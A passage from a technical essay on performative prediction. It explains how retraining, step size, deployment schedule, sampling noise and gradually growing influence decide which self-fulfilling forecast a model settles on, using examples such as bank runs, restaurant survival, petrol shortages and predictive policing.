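The mismatch is milder on the bank-run curve, where the performative risk has a local minimum near 0.03 but retraining from there settles at 0.1. In Dong and colleagues' example, the risk minima coincide with the points where retraining settles, because the event is certain at both points and the curve is flat there.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are likely to be very hard to verify in complex settings. They offer simpler conditions on the loss and the distribution map that would guarantee the assumptions, but one of these is demanding. As the model moves away from θ*, the data distribution must change by at most a constant times the square of the distance, so small moves must have almost no effect on the data. For a single forecast, this means the response curve must have zero slope at the destination. The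 bank-run curve does not meet this condition at its lower crossing.

The developer would also need to know how the data respond to every model in a region, not only those already deployed. Anyone who knew the distribution map well enough to compute the constants could instead simulate retraining from any starting model. The theorem is most useful when someone can bound the data's response without knowing it exactly, for example because a regulation limits how far a bank may vary its interest rates.

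### When the population carries the history

Where retraining settles depends on more than the starting parameters if people also remember earlier models, which the distribution map does not allow for. In *Which Echo Chamber?*, an earlier version of the same work, Dong and Ratliff simulate a company that trains a classifier to decide which applicants to hire. Applicants belong to one of two groups, and their true productivity does not depend on their group. Fewer members of group 1 apply in the next round if the group makes up less than 30 per cent of the people hired, and more apply if it makes up more than 30 per cent, until they make up half of the applicants.

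The company retrains on 100 new applicants in each round. Dong and Ratliff start the process once with a classifier that favours group 1 and once with a classifier that disfavours it. After 300 rounds, both classifiers have learned to ignore group membership, as they should. But group 1 is still well represented among the applicants after the favourable start and has dwindled after the unfavourable one. An auditor who examined only the final classifiers would miss this lasting effect of the first classifier on the applicant pool.

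*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies a market in which users can move between several services. Each group of users shifts its time toward the services that predict its tastes best, and each service retrains on its current users without knowing which group they belong to. If a service happens to do slightly better for young users, it attracts more of them and uses their data to improve further, while its competitors lose the data they would need to catch up.

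Unlike those of Dong and colleagues, these dynamics have an exact Lyapunov function, the *total risk*, which is the loss averaged over all users and the services they use. The total risk falls when users move to a better service and when a service fits its users better. It never rises, although the loss of an individual service or group can rise for a while. An isolated local minimum of the total risk therefore attracts all nearby starting points, and an equilibrium that isn't a local minimum is unstable.

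Almost all stable outcomes are *segmented*, meaning that each group uses only one service. This is because, when the services always fit their current users as well as possible, the total risk is a concave function of how the groups divide their time, so its minima lie at the extremes, where no group divides its time. The exceptions are outcomes in which a group uses several services that each already make the best possible predictions for it. Dean and colleagues show that arbitrarily small changes in the groups' loss functions eliminate these exceptions.

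Which groups end up using the same service depends on how they are divided at the start. In one simulation by Dean and colleagues, three groups of equal size begin by dividing their time equally between two services, which is an unstable equilibrium. The researchers disturb it slightly in three different ways, and each time the market settles on a different division of the groups. Groups also separate in their simulation with Californian census data, where three services predict commuting times for six racial groups. These groups start out spread almost evenly over the services, and each ends up using only one.

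The divisions can differ greatly in quality. Dean and colleagues construct a family of examples with three groups and two services. In one of them, two groups each make up 45 per cent of the users and the third makes up 10 per cent. The best parameters for them are 0, 1 and 5, and a group's loss is its squared distance from the parameter of its service. If the two large groups share a service, the parameters settle at 0.5 and 5, and the total risk is 0.225. If the second large group instead starts out with the small group, the parameters settle at 0 and about 1.73, and the total risk is about 1.31. No group would gain by switching, so the worse division is stable too. As the third group shrinks and its best parameter moves further from the others, the ratio between the two total risks can grow without limit.

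### Influence that grows gradually

All these examples start with the feedback at full strength. A new model usually has few users at first, and its influence grows as more people come to rely on it. Suppose that a model forecasts the probability p that a new restaurant will survive its first year, and that lenders and landlords consult it before they offer terms. Let the response curve be

f(p) = σ(h + k(2p − 1)),

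where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The number h describes local business conditions, and k is the model's influence. If k = 0, a restaurant survives with probability σ(h) whatever the forecast. If k is positive, forecasts above ½ improve its chances and forecasts below ½ reduce them.

When h = 0.2, 55 per cent of restaurants would survive without the model. If the model's influence is k = 4, there are three self-fulfilling forecasts, at about 0.027, 0.450 and 0.983. Full retraining moves forecasts away from the middle one, towards 0.027 if they start below it and 0.983 if they start above it. If the developer launches the model with a forecast of 0.40, which is too pessimistic, successive rounds of full retraining give 0.354, 0.276, 0.169 and 0.080, and the forecast eventually settles at 0.027, with almost every restaurant closing.

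Now suppose that the same pessimistic model begins with no influence. After one round of retraining, its forecast is 0.55, because outcomes don't yet depend on it. If k then rises slowly enough for retraining to keep up, the forecast follows the self-fulfilling value as it moves:

| Influence k | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.98 |

The starting model has no effect in this case. The curve's slope is never more than k/2, so for k below 2 there is only one destination, and retraining removes the initial error before the influence is strong enough to preserve it. The other two crossings appear near 0.26 when k reaches about 2.6. By then the forecast is already at about 0.91, and it never comes near them. The growth doesn't have to be very slow. A single round at k = 1 takes the forecast from 0.40 to 0.50, which is above the dividing point of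 0.450 for k = 4, so the developer could then raise k straight to 4 and retraining would still reach the upper destination.

A gradual launch removes the influence of the first model, but the forecast still depends heavily on conditions at the time. If h is −0.2 instead, so that 45 per cent of restaurants would survive without the model, the forecast follows the mirror image of this path and ends at 0.017. A difference of ten percentage points in the original survival rate thus leads to final forecasts more than 96 points apart. If h is exactly 0, the forecast stays at ½ until k reaches 2. Above that, ½ becomes a repelling crossing, and any small disturbance pushes the forecast towards either the high or the low value.

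### Why later conditions may not undo the result

Suppose that the restaurant model has reached k = 4 with a forecast of 0.983, and business conditions then get slowly worse. The forecast hardly changes. The table compares this history with that of a model that started low:

| Survival rate without the model | Forecast after a high start | Forecast after a low start |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (h = 0.2) | 98.3% | 2.7% |
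| 38% (h = −0.5) | 96.0% | 1.2% |
| 27% (h = −1.0) | 90.1% | 0.7% |
| 25% (h = −1.1) | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The high forecast persists until h falls below about −1.07, where only 26 per cent of restaurants would survive without the model. At this point, called a *fold*, the upper crossing meets the repelling one at about 0.85, and both disappear. Retraining then takes the forecast below 1 per cent.

When conditions recover, the low forecast remains self-fulfilling until h rises above 1.07, where 74 per cent of restaurants would survive without the model. The present state therefore depends on the direction of past changes, which is called *hysteresis*. For any underlying survival rate between 26 and 74 per cent, both the low and the high forecast are possible, and present conditions don't determine which one holds. For example, a town that adopted the model in a bad year, with h = −0.2, can still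 have a forecast of 2.7 per cent after h has recovered to 0.2, while an identical town that adopted it later has a forecast of 98.3 per cent.

The collapse can also come long after its cause. If h drops from −1.0 to −1.1 and stays there, the forecast starts at 0.90 and is still 0.82 after fifteen rounds of full retraining. Just past the fold, the curve runs very close to the diagonal, so each round changes the forecast very little. The forecast falls below ½ only in the 23rd round, and two rounds later it is 0.01. A developer who watched only the first fifteen rounds would probably conclude that the model had adjusted to slightly worse conditions.

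### Following a solution on purpose

Game theorists have long used gradual change to choose between equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, and a game can have several such equilibria. John Harsanyi proposed the *tracing procedure* in 1975 and developed it with Reinhard Selten in a 1988 book. Herings and van den Elzen's *Computation of the Nash Equilibrium Selected by the Tracing Procedure* describes it as a way to turn arbitrary prior beliefs about the other players into equilibrium beliefs.

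The players first face a simple game G₀ in which their prior beliefs alone determine the best strategy. The theorist then mixes in the real game G by degrees,

Gₜ = (1 − t)G₀ + tG,

and follows the equilibrium as t goes from 0 to 1. For almost all games, this leads to a single equilibrium of G. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (2026) examines a related method that resembles the growth of influence even more closely. The players initially give every action the same probability, and the weight on their payoffs then increases.

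Both are examples of a *homotopy method*, which solves a hard problem by gradually changing an easy one into it. Herings and Peeters (2006), in *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory*, attribute the success of these methods to a theorem Felix Browder proved in 1960. If a function changes continuously and always maps a suitable set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, into itself, then a connected set of fixed points joins a fixed point of the initial function to one of the final function. In the restaurant example, the easy problem is k = 0, where 0.55 is the only self-fulfilling forecast. Browder's theorem guarantees that 0.55 is connected to one of the three forecasts at k = 4, and the calculation above shows that this forecast is 0.983.

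Under mild conditions, the connected set is a single path. Herings and Peeters use a haunted house to explain why one can't get lost on such a path. Every room has at most two doors, and a visitor who comes in through the only entrance always leaves each room by the door not yet used. Returning to an earlier room would require that room to have a third door, so in a finite house the visitor must eventually reach a room with only one door.

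The walk may be extremely long, though. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) prove in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* that finding the equilibrium selected by the tracing procedure is *PSPACE-complete*, even for two players. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. Computer scientists don't expect any of them to have a fast general solution.

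The proof starts from a house with 2ⁿ rooms and a short description of how the doors connect them. Finding the last room on a visitor's route through the house is already PSPACE-complete. Goldberg and colleagues build games in which the tracing procedure follows the same route. Finding some Nash equilibrium is also thought to be hard, but anyone can quickly check whether a proposed answer is an equilibrium. There is no obvious quick way to check that it is the one the tracing procedure reaches.

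They prove a similar result for continuous functions that map a three-dimensional cube to itself. So even with only three parameters and an exact formula for how outcomes respond, someone may have no shortcut to the solution that path-following selects. These worst cases rely on extremely intricate functions, and nothing suggests that the response to a credit model is that intricate. The theorem also concerns path-following rather than retraining.

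### Where retraining leaves the path

Retraining under slowly growing influence follows the same path as a homotopy method only until the path folds. At a fold, the path of fixed points turns around, so following it further means decreasing t for a while before increasing it again. Goldberg and colleagues construct cases where t reverses direction exponentially many times and swings repeatedly between values below ¼ and above ¾. A computer can follow these reversals by lowering t, but a model's influence doesn't shrink in the same way. When influence grows past the fold, the stable point disappears and retraining moves to another one.

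In the restaurant example at k = 4, path-following and retraining take different routes as conditions worsen. At the fold near h = −1.07, a path-following algorithm would let h rise again and follow the repelling crossing down from 0.85, past 0.450 at h = 0.2, to about 0.15 at h = 1.07. It would then turn and follow the low forecasts as h fell. Retraining would never stay at those intermediate forecasts, because the slightest error would drive it away. It would drop directly to the low forecast while h stayed fixed. Both methods reach the same forecast in this case.

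When there are more than two attracting forecasts, retraining and the tracing procedure can end at different ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that as influence k grows, a high attracting forecast disappears in a fold at 0.8 when k = 3. By then, another attracting forecast has appeared at 0.55, with a repelling one just below it. Retraining falls from 0.8 and stops at 0.55. The traced path instead turns back at the fold, follows a repelling forecast down to k = 1.5, and then turns forward along a third attracting forecast near 0.2. It never reaches the forecast at 0.55 because no continuous line of self-fulfilling forecasts connects that forecast to the start. Tracing would therefore give the wrong prediction of where retraining ends, even if the response curve were known perfectly at every level of influence.

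## How step size and retraining schedule decide the destination

Two developers can launch the same forecast and face the same response curve but end at different self-fulfilling forecasts because one takes larger steps or deploys new versions less often. A large step can carry a forecast past a dividing point that a series of small steps would never reach.

### Which stable points can attract

For the loss ½(p − y)², a gradient step is p → p + η(f(p) − p). Let p* be a self-fulfilling forecast and let s be the feedback slope there, f′(p*). If the current forecast is p* + e, where e is a small error, the event happens with a probability close to p* + se. The next forecast is then about

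p* + e + η(se − e) = p* + (1 − η(1 − s))e.

Each round therefore multiplies the error by 1 − η(1 − s). The error dies out if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which means that

0 < η(1 − s) < 2.

If s is above 1, the product η(1 − s) is negative at every step size, so the crossing repels nearby forecasts. If s is below 1, the crossing attracts them as long as η is less than 2/(1 − s). With full retraining (η = 1), this means s must be between −1 and 1, but if the developer can make the steps as small as necessary, s only has to be below 1. Treutlein and Hudson prove the small-step result for other strictly proper scoring rules too, if the rule is smooth enough and the forecast starts close enough to p*.

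These requirements differ only where the slope is −1 or lower, meaning that forecasts are strongly self-defeating. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a navigation service that forecasts trip times. If it forecasts a faster trip than usual, more drivers choose the route and the trip becomes slower. In the paper's version, a forecast that is one minute too low adds less than a minute to the trip. Suppose instead that it adds two minutes, and that the trip usually takes 30. Starting from a forecast of 29 minutes, full retraining gives 32, 26 and 38, and the errors keep doubling. With η = 0.5, the forecasts are 30.5, 29.75 and 30.125, and converge to 30.

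Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated gradient descent converges if the sensitivity ε is below γ/(γ + β). Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors raise this limit to γ/β, the same as for full retraining, and show that no higher limit would work in general. They construct a problem in which each step multiplies the error by 1 − η(γ − εβ), so if ε is above γ/β, the error grows whatever the step size. But the feedback in that problem is positive, and ε measures the strength of feedback, not its direction. The limit therefore doesn't guarantee convergence for the navigation service with a slope of −2, although small steps do converge there.

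### Several parameters at once

For a model with several parameters, a matrix J replaces the slope. Each entry is how far one best-fitting parameter moves when one deployed parameter moves by one unit. The *eigenvalues* of J are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks errors in particular directions. If an eigenvalue is a complex number, J also rotates errors.

For squared loss with equal weight on every parameter, the stable point attracts nearby models if |1 − η(1 − sᵢ)| < 1 for every eigenvalue sᵢ, where η is the step size. With full retraining (η = 1), every eigenvalue must have an absolute value below 1. With small enough steps, only the real parts must be below 1. For each eigenvalue a + bi, η must be less than 2(1 − a)/((1 − a)² + b²).

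Suppose a model makes two forecasts. An error of one unit in the first raises the outcome of the second by two units, and an error of one unit in the second lowers the outcome of the first by two. The eigenvalues are 2i and −2i. Each round of full retraining rotates the error by 90 degrees and doubles it, so the forecasts spiral away from the stable point. If the step size η is below 0.4, they spiral inward. With η = 0.2, each round reduces the distance from the stable point by about 11 per cent.

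Li and Wai (2024) point out in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* that when one parameter's effect on another differs from the other's effect on it, the average gradient may not be the gradient of any function. Picturing retraining as a ball rolling down a landscape is then misleading, because there may be no landscape whose slope it follows.

### When step size affects only the speed

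If the response curve rises throughout and the step size η is at most 1, the step size doesn't affect the destination. Full retraining can't carry a forecast past a crossing on such a curve, and a smaller step moves it only part of the same distance, so the dividing points don't move.

On the bank-run curve, a start of 0.5 leads to 0.1 with full retraining and with any smaller step. Near 0.1, each round of full retraining multiplies the error by 0.4, while a round with η = 0.1 multiplies it by 0.94. Because smaller steps lead to the same forecast as full retraining, the dividing point on Dong and colleagues' example curve is 0.227 both under full retraining and in their analysis of repeated gradient descent in the limit of very small steps.

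### A curve on which step size decides

The destination can depend on the step size if the curve falls steeply somewhere. Suppose that an app forecasts the probability that a town's petrol stations will run dry over the weekend. If the forecast is very low, suppliers cancel their extra deliveries and a shortage becomes likely. A moderate forecast keeps the deliveries coming without alarming drivers. A high forecast sets off panic buying. Let the response curve consist of straight lines through these invented points:

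| Forecast | Probability of a shortage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 0.65 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 |

The self-fulfilling forecasts are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and retraining moves nearby forecasts away from 0.5. If the app starts with a forecast of 0.05, the probability of a shortage is 0.725. Full retraining moves the forecast to 0.725 and then to 0.8, where it stays. With a step size of η = 0.2, the forecast moves to 0.185, then to 0.1985, and settles at 0.2. The app ends up accurate in both cases, but the town runs out of petrol four times as often with full retraining.

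The first step decides the outcome. It takes the forecast to 0.05 + 0.675η, which is above 0.5 if η is greater than 2/3. Any smaller step leaves the forecast below 0.5, and it then settles at 0.2. The starting forecasts that lead to 0.8 therefore depend on the step size:

| Step size η | Starting forecasts that lead to 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | above 0.5 |
| 0.6 | above 0.5 or below 0.024 |
| 0.8 | above 0.5 or below 0.085 |
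| 1 | above 0.5 or below 0.114 |

For step sizes above 5/9, the basin of 0.8 has two separate parts, with part of the basin of 0.2 between them. An app whose first forecast is far too optimistic can therefore end at 0.8, while one whose first forecast is slightly less optimistic ends at 0.2.

Even under full retraining, forecasts that start near the low forecast of 0.2 settle on it. A forecast of 0.18 gives 0.27 and then 0.2, because the curve is flat just above 0.2. A developer who tested full retraining only near 0.2 would find it stable and wouldn't know that a start of 0.05 leads elsewhere.

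If the step size changes over time, the order of the step sizes also matters. Starting from 0.05, a single step with η = 0.2 reaches 0.185, and from there even full retraining leads to 0.2. A developer who starts at 0.05 with one round of full retraining and then switches to η = 0.2 ends at 0.8. Developers of neural networks often start with a low learning rate and raise it gradually, usually to keep early training stable. On this curve, that practice, called warm-up, would also lead to the lower forecast.

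The learning rate in a training script may not equal the η in these formulas. With the logarithmic score, a gradient step applied directly to the probability has an effective step size of the learning rate divided by p(1 − p). A learning rate of 0.04 gives a step size of 0.16 at a forecast of 0.5, but 0.84 at a forecast of 0.05, which is enough to move the petrol app to 0.8. Most classifiers instead adjust the logit, which for small changes gives an effective step size of the learning rate multiplied by p(1 − p). The app would then need a learning rate above about 4.4 to cross the dividing point from 0.05. So two developers with the same loss, data and learning rate can end at different forecasts if one adjusts probabilities and the other adjusts logits.

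### Deploying after every step or after several

A developer can also take longer steps at the same learning rate by waiting longer between deployments. Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors compare two schedules. Under *greedy deployment*, the developer makes one gradient update from a single new data point and immediately deploys the result. Under *lazy deployment*, the developer makes several updates using data from the same deployed version before replacing it.

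Suppose that each update uses enough data for the average outcome to match f(p). While the deployed forecast stays at p, the event's probability stays at f(p), and each update multiplies the gap between the developer's draft and f(p) by 1 − η. After k updates, the developer deploys

p + (1 − (1 − η)ᵏ)(f(p) − p).

This is the same as one step of size 1 − (1 − η)ᵏ. As k increases, this combined step size approaches 1, so lazy deployment approaches full retraining.

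Suppose the petrol app's developer makes one update a day with η = 0.2, again starting from 0.05. If the developer deploys every four days, the effective step size is 0.590, the first new version forecasts 0.449, and later versions settle at 0.2. If the developer deploys every five days, the effective step size is 0.672, the first new version forecasts 0.504, just above the dividing point, and later versions settle at 0.8. The release schedule therefore determines which forecast the app settles on, though nobody on the team would think of it as affecting petrol shortages.

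Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume feedback so weak that there is only one stable point, so in their setting the schedule affects only how many samples and deployments it takes to get there. To bring the expected squared distance from the stable point below δ, greedy deployment needs a number of samples and deployments proportional to 1/δ. Lazy deployment can use far fewer deployments if the developer collects more samples between them. According to the survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues, Drusvyatskiy and Xiao prove that several other training algorithms also converge to a stable point, including one that clips large gradients.

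In simulations by Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors, greedy deployment converged faster when feedback was weak, and lazy deployment when it was strong. They also suggest that lazy deployment works better from a poor starting model, because the initial error fades faster. The suggestion is reasonable when there is only one destination, but it can fail when there are several, as in the petrol app, where waiting longer between deployments sends a poor starting forecast to 0.8.

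In one simulation of credit applicants, they set ε to 100, although the theorems guarantee convergence only below about 0.01. Lazy deployment came much closer to the stable point than greedy deployment. But they had found that point by running full retraining until it settled. With feedback this strong, there could be other stable points, and a greedy run heading to one of them would have looked slow or failed. The results don't indicate that this happened, but the experiment could not have detected it.

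### Losses with several minima

A neural network can have several locally best fits even to a fixed dataset. Li and Wai therefore look for δ-stationary models, for which the average gradient on the data the model itself gives rise to has a squared length of at most δ. They prove that greedy deployment reaches such models on average, but with a remaining δ that grows with both the sensitivity ε of the data and the noise in the gradients. With exact gradients and weak feedback, the remaining δ is proportional to ε² instead of ε. Lazy deployment achieves a similar reduction if the developer makes enough updates between deployments.

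These results hold even when feedback is strong, but their guarantees are then loose. They also don't determine which stationary model training reaches. For a single forecast under the loss ½(p − y)², the squared gradient is (f(p) − p)². On the bank-run curve, this is below 0.003 for every forecast between 0.1 and 0.9, so with δ = 0.003 all of them count as stationary, including the repelling forecast at 0.6. A small gradient is therefore weak evidence that retraining has converged.

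In one experiment, Li and Wai trained a small neural network to filter spam, using 4,601 emails, while simulated spammers changed their messages to evade it. The gradients became small under both schedules, and lazy deployment needed fewer samples when the spammers reacted very strongly. Li and Wai compared the sizes of the gradients, not the resulting filters, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two schedules led to different filters.

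### When people anticipate the next update

The distribution map used so far assumes that people respond to the model in use. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that people may behave differently if the developer updates much faster than they do. It describes a case in which ride-sharing drivers went offline together to create an apparent shortage, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then returned. The drivers were responding to the prices they expected the algorithm to set next.

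Zrnic and her co-authors treat this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The slower player effectively moves first, because the faster one can adapt fully before the slower one moves again. A company that updates slowly can therefore reach the model that works best for it after people respond, but only if it accounts for the model's influence by trying slightly different models and tracking its losses. A company that updates quickly can use ordinary gradient descent, and people then steer toward the outcome that is best for them, given how the company will respond.

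In one example, a company predicts an outcome from features that people can inflate by up to 2 units. Before anyone inflates them, the features predict the outcome perfectly with a weight of 1. If the company updates slowly, people inflate by the full 2 units. The company then reduces the weight to 0.2, so people's predictions rise by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the company updates quickly, people know that more inflation will lower the weight, so they inflate by only 1 unit. The weight is then 0.5, and their predictions rise by 0.5. The company also does better, with an expected loss of 0.25 instead of 0.4.

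With fast updates, people hold back from inflating their features further only because they expect the company to react. If the weight stayed fixed at 0.5, they would gain by inflating more, so the outcome is not a stable point in the usual sense. The update speed changes which outcomes are possible here, while in the petrol example it only selects among fixed ones. The difference between fast and slow updates disappears if people can inflate by no more than 1 unit. The theory also requires a large difference in speed, and it assumes that people learn to anticipate the company's reaction, which is plausible for organised drivers but less so for individual loan applicants.

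### The economists' version

Economists studied essentially the same problem decades earlier. It arises in economics because people's expectations about prices affect the prices they later use to revise those expectations. *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models*, from the online course QuantEcon, presents the framework that Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent published in 1989. People have a *perceived law of motion*, a rule they believe describes the economy. When they act on it, they produce an *actual law of motion*. In a rational expectations equilibrium, the two laws are the same.

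If φ stands for the perceived rule and T(φ) for the actual one, an equilibrium is a φ with T(φ) = φ, so T plays the role of the response curve. In *least-squares learning*, people fit a regression to all the data so far and refit it as new data arrive. Whether they learn a given equilibrium generally depends on its *E-stability*, short for expectational stability. An equilibrium is E-stable if it attracts nearby rules under the equation

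dφ/dτ = T(φ) − φ,

where τ is a notional time. This is the case if every eigenvalue of the matrix of slopes of T at the equilibrium has a real part below 1, which is the condition for small steps given above. Evans and Honkapohja established the connection between E-stability and this kind of learning for a wider class of linear models.

The conditions match because least-squares learning takes smaller and smaller steps. When people average all past outcomes, the hundredth outcome moves the average only a hundredth of the way toward that outcome. A navigation service that forecast the average of all past trips would therefore settle at 30 minutes, even with a slope of −2. Economists also use E-stability to rule out some equilibria when a model has several. On the bank-run curve, it rules out 0.6 but leaves both 0.1 and 0.9 as possible destinations.

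A developer's choice of training data can change the destination in the same way, because it determines η. Fitting each version only to the latest batch sets η to 1, while fitting it to all the data so far makes η smaller in every round. Suppose the petrol app's first forecast of 0.05 comes from one batch collected before launch. If the developer discards this batch after launch, the next forecast is 0.725 and the app ends at 0.8. If the developer keeps it and adds an equally large new batch, the next forecast is the average of 0.05 and 0.725, about 0.39, and with further batches the app slowly approaches 0.2.

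*Generalized Stochastic Gradient Learning* (Evans, Honkapohja and Williams, 2005) shows, however, that the stability conditions for ordinary gradient learning, which takes small gradient steps, are related to E-stability, the condition for least-squares learning, but not always the same. It also shows that gradient learning is sensitive to units of measurement, because unlike least-squares learning it doesn't adjust for the scale of each input. In a regression, expressing a length in centimetres instead of metres makes the effective step for its coefficient 10,000 times as large.

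When a model has several parameters, the choice between full retraining and gradient steps can determine whether it converges to a stable point. Suppose a model makes two forecasts, with errors x and y, and both outcomes shift by 2(x − y). One round of full retraining makes the two errors equal, and the next makes them both zero. Gradient steps also converge if the loss weights the two forecasts equally and the step size η is below 2. But if the loss weights squared errors in the first forecast four times as heavily as in the second, gradient steps of any size move the model away from the stable point. Smaller steps therefore reliably make retraining converge for a single forecast, but they can fail when a model has many parameters.

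### Very large steps

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies what happens when developers with strong influence keep their learning rates fixed. Its example is a group of hedge funds that predict the same prices and move those prices by trading on their predictions. Each fund fits a linear model whose weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The more weight the funds put on a feature, the less that feature contributes to the outcome, so the feedback is negative. After each round, a fund uses exponentiated gradient descent to update its model, multiplying each weight by a factor that depends on the loss gradient for that weight and then rescaling the weights so they still add up to 1.

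There is only one stable point, and it minimises the funds' total loss. Piliouras and Yu prove that, under some technical conditions, the funds converge to it if their learning rates are small enough, even if they start from different models. But Piliouras and Yu also prove that, for any fixed learning rate shared by all the funds, models with two features become chaotic once the funds' combined influence L is large enough. Chaos here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate.

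In their simulated example, the funds should put a weight of 0.7 on the first feature. If they all start from the same model, each round multiplies a small error in this weight by

1 − 4.2η(1 + L).

This has the same form as the multiplier for a single forecast, with a feedback slope of −L. At a learning rate of 0.05, the error shrinks only if L is below about 8.5. Eight funds that each have an influence of 1 could therefore settle, but adding a ninth would drive their forecasts away from the stable point, even if every learning rate stayed the same. Piliouras and Yu simulated L = 14 at this learning rate and found chaotic behaviour, which persisted when they estimated the gradients from small samples.

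When there are several stable points, large steps can make some of them repel while others still attract. On the bank-run curve, the lower forecast of 0.1 attracts only if η is below 3.3, while the upper forecast of 0.9 attracts up to about 5.6. With η = 4, only the upper one attracts, but some starts never reach it. From 0.7, the forecast settles at 0.9, but from 0.5 it ends up jumping between about 0.035 and 0.225, on either side of the lower stable point.

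Large steps can make the outcome hard to predict even when the model doesn't influence its data. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, study the static problem of finding two vectors, u and v, whose inner product equals a target number. Infinitely many pairs solve it. For almost every starting point, they give an exact critical step size below which gradient descent converges to a solution and above which it doesn't. If u and v are single numbers that both start near 3 and the target is 1, the critical step size is about 0.25.

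Close to the critical step size, tiny changes in the starting point can lead to solution vectors of very different lengths. If the developer adds a penalty on large values, the boundary between the starting points that converge and those that don't becomes a *fractal*, with intricate detail at every scale. Near that boundary, knowing the starting point more precisely does little to help predict whether training will converge. Liang and Montúfar also report signs of chaos in deep neural networks trained on real data.

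Without the penalty, every solution to this problem has the same inner product, so if the model's prediction were that product, a population responding to it couldn't tell the solutions apart. In larger networks, two solutions that fit the training data equally well may make different predictions for new people. So if two retraining runs end at different models, an investigator can't conclude that the models' influence on their data caused the difference, because large steps alone could have caused it.

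## How sampling noise and unrecorded outcomes change the destination

A response curve gives the probability of an event, but a developer sees only a finite number of outcomes. On Dong and colleagues' curve, where the dividing point is 0.227, a forecast of 0.25 makes the event happen with probability 0.276. With unlimited data, repeated retraining would raise the forecast to 1. But if the developer fits each new model to 100 outcomes, and the event happens in 22 or fewer of them, the next forecast falls below the dividing point. The chance of this is 12.4 per cent. With 1,000 outcomes it is about 0.02 per cent. With 10,000, the dividing point is 11 standard deviations below the expected frequency, so the risk is negligible.

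Later batches can also push the forecast across the dividing point, in either direction. A forecast that starts at 0.25 and is retrained on 100 outcomes at a time has roughly a one in six chance of ending at 0. Most of the risk comes in the first few rounds, because retraining soon moves the forecast away from the dividing point while the noise stays about the same size. Once the forecast reaches 0, the event never happens, so no later sample can change the forecast.

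Feedback also magnifies sampling error even when there is only one destination. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies prediction sets once retraining has settled. These sets should contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency, such as 90 per cent. If the strength of the feedback, L, is below 1, the amount of data needed for a given precision grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Feedback of 0.5 therefore requires four times as much data as no feedback, and feedback of 0.9 a hundred times as much.

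If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the chosen frequency with a fixed amount of data unless it sometimes gives the useless answer that any outcome is possible. The proof compares two populations. In the first, a forecast of p makes the event happen with probability p + ε, up to a maximum of 1 − ε. In the second, the probability is p − ε, down to a minimum of ε. With ε = 0.001, a forecast of 0.5 produces event rates of 0.501 and 0.499, and it would take about a million outcomes to tell these apart reliably. But the only self-fulfilling forecast is 0.999 in the first population and 0.001 in the second.

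### Urns and police patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple random process to study how early luck can persist. A police department has one officer and two areas, A and B. It keeps an urn with a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day, the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

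If the officer is equally likely to discover a crime in either area, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the initial numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one area ends up with more than 90 per cent of the patrols. If it starts with 100 of each, the final share is usually within seven percentage points of one half. On average, the final share equals the initial one, so if the old records are biased toward one area, the department never learns that the areas are the same.

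In terms of the response curve, if A gets a share x of the patrols, it also supplies a share x of the new incidents. The curve therefore lies on the diagonal and every share is self-fulfilling. If the officer discovers crime at different rates, λ_A and λ_B, A's share of new incidents is

f(x) = λ_A x / (λ_A x + λ_B (1 − x)).

This curve meets the diagonal only at 0 and 1, and only one of these points attracts. If the rates are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the patrols approaches 100 per cent with probability 1, provided the urn starts with both colours. B does have the higher rate, but its share of the patrols greatly exaggerates the difference.

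The theorem describes the limit, which may be very far away. If we ignore chance, the odds in B's favour grow only as the eleventh root of the number of incidents recorded there. B's count would have to grow by a factor of 9¹¹, or about 31 billion, to raise its share of patrols from 50 to 90 per cent. With rates this close, early luck would determine the split throughout the life of any police department.

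The process is much faster if the department discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with data from Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of being removed each day. The two areas with the most past incidents started with 609 and 379 balls and had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents per day. In proportion to these rates, the first area should get 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but its share moved toward 100 per cent over 1,000 simulated days. Discarding records keeps the urn small, so each new incident continues to matter. Even if two areas have equal crime rates, discarding records at random will eventually remove the last ball of one colour, and that area will never get another patrol.

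Reports from residents reduce the problem because they reach the department wherever it sends the officer. They act like the stable signal in Hardt's analysis, and the effect of early luck dies out. But some exaggeration remains. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the first Oakland area 59.9 per cent of patrols instead of 56.7.

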